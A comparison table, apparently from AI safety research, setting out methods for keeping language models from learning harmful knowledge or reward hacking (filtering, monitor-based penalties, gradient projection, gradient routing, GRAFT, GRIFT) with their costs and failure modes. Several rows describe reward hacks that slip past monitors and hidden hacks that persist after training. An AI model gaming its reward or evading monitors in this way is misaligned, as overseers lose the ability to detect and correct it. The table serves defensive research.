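| Data filtering | A verdict on every example | Running a classifier over the data | Whatever the missed examples taught | Missed examples train the whole network |
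| Reward penalty | A monitor's verdict on every response | Running the monitor | The ability to hack, and hacks the monitor misses | Favours hacks that the monitor never catches |
| Fixed weight on a safety loss | Examples of safe behaviour | Training on those examples | Existing knowledge, including harmful knowledge | The best weight varies by task |
| Gradient projection | From one to a few hundred reference examples | 28% more time for SPF, 3.8 times the memory-hours for SafeGrad | Existing knowledge, including harmful knowledge | Adam can partly undo it, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune without it |
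| Gradient routing in pretraining | Confident labels for part of the data | For SGTM, a loss of general ability equal to 5–6% of training compute | Whatever the retain parameters learned from unlabelled data | Worse general ability than filtering, and no clear advantage in relearning tests |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some hacks, and usually anchor tasks | Running the monitor and sampling anchor responses | The retain adapter, with any hidden hacks it learned | Hidden hacks that differ too much from flagged ones, and lost task skill |
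| GRIFT with fine-tuning | 32 inspected responses | A gradient for every response | Hacking learned before the chosen checkpoint | Detection worsens once hacks exceed 90% of responses |
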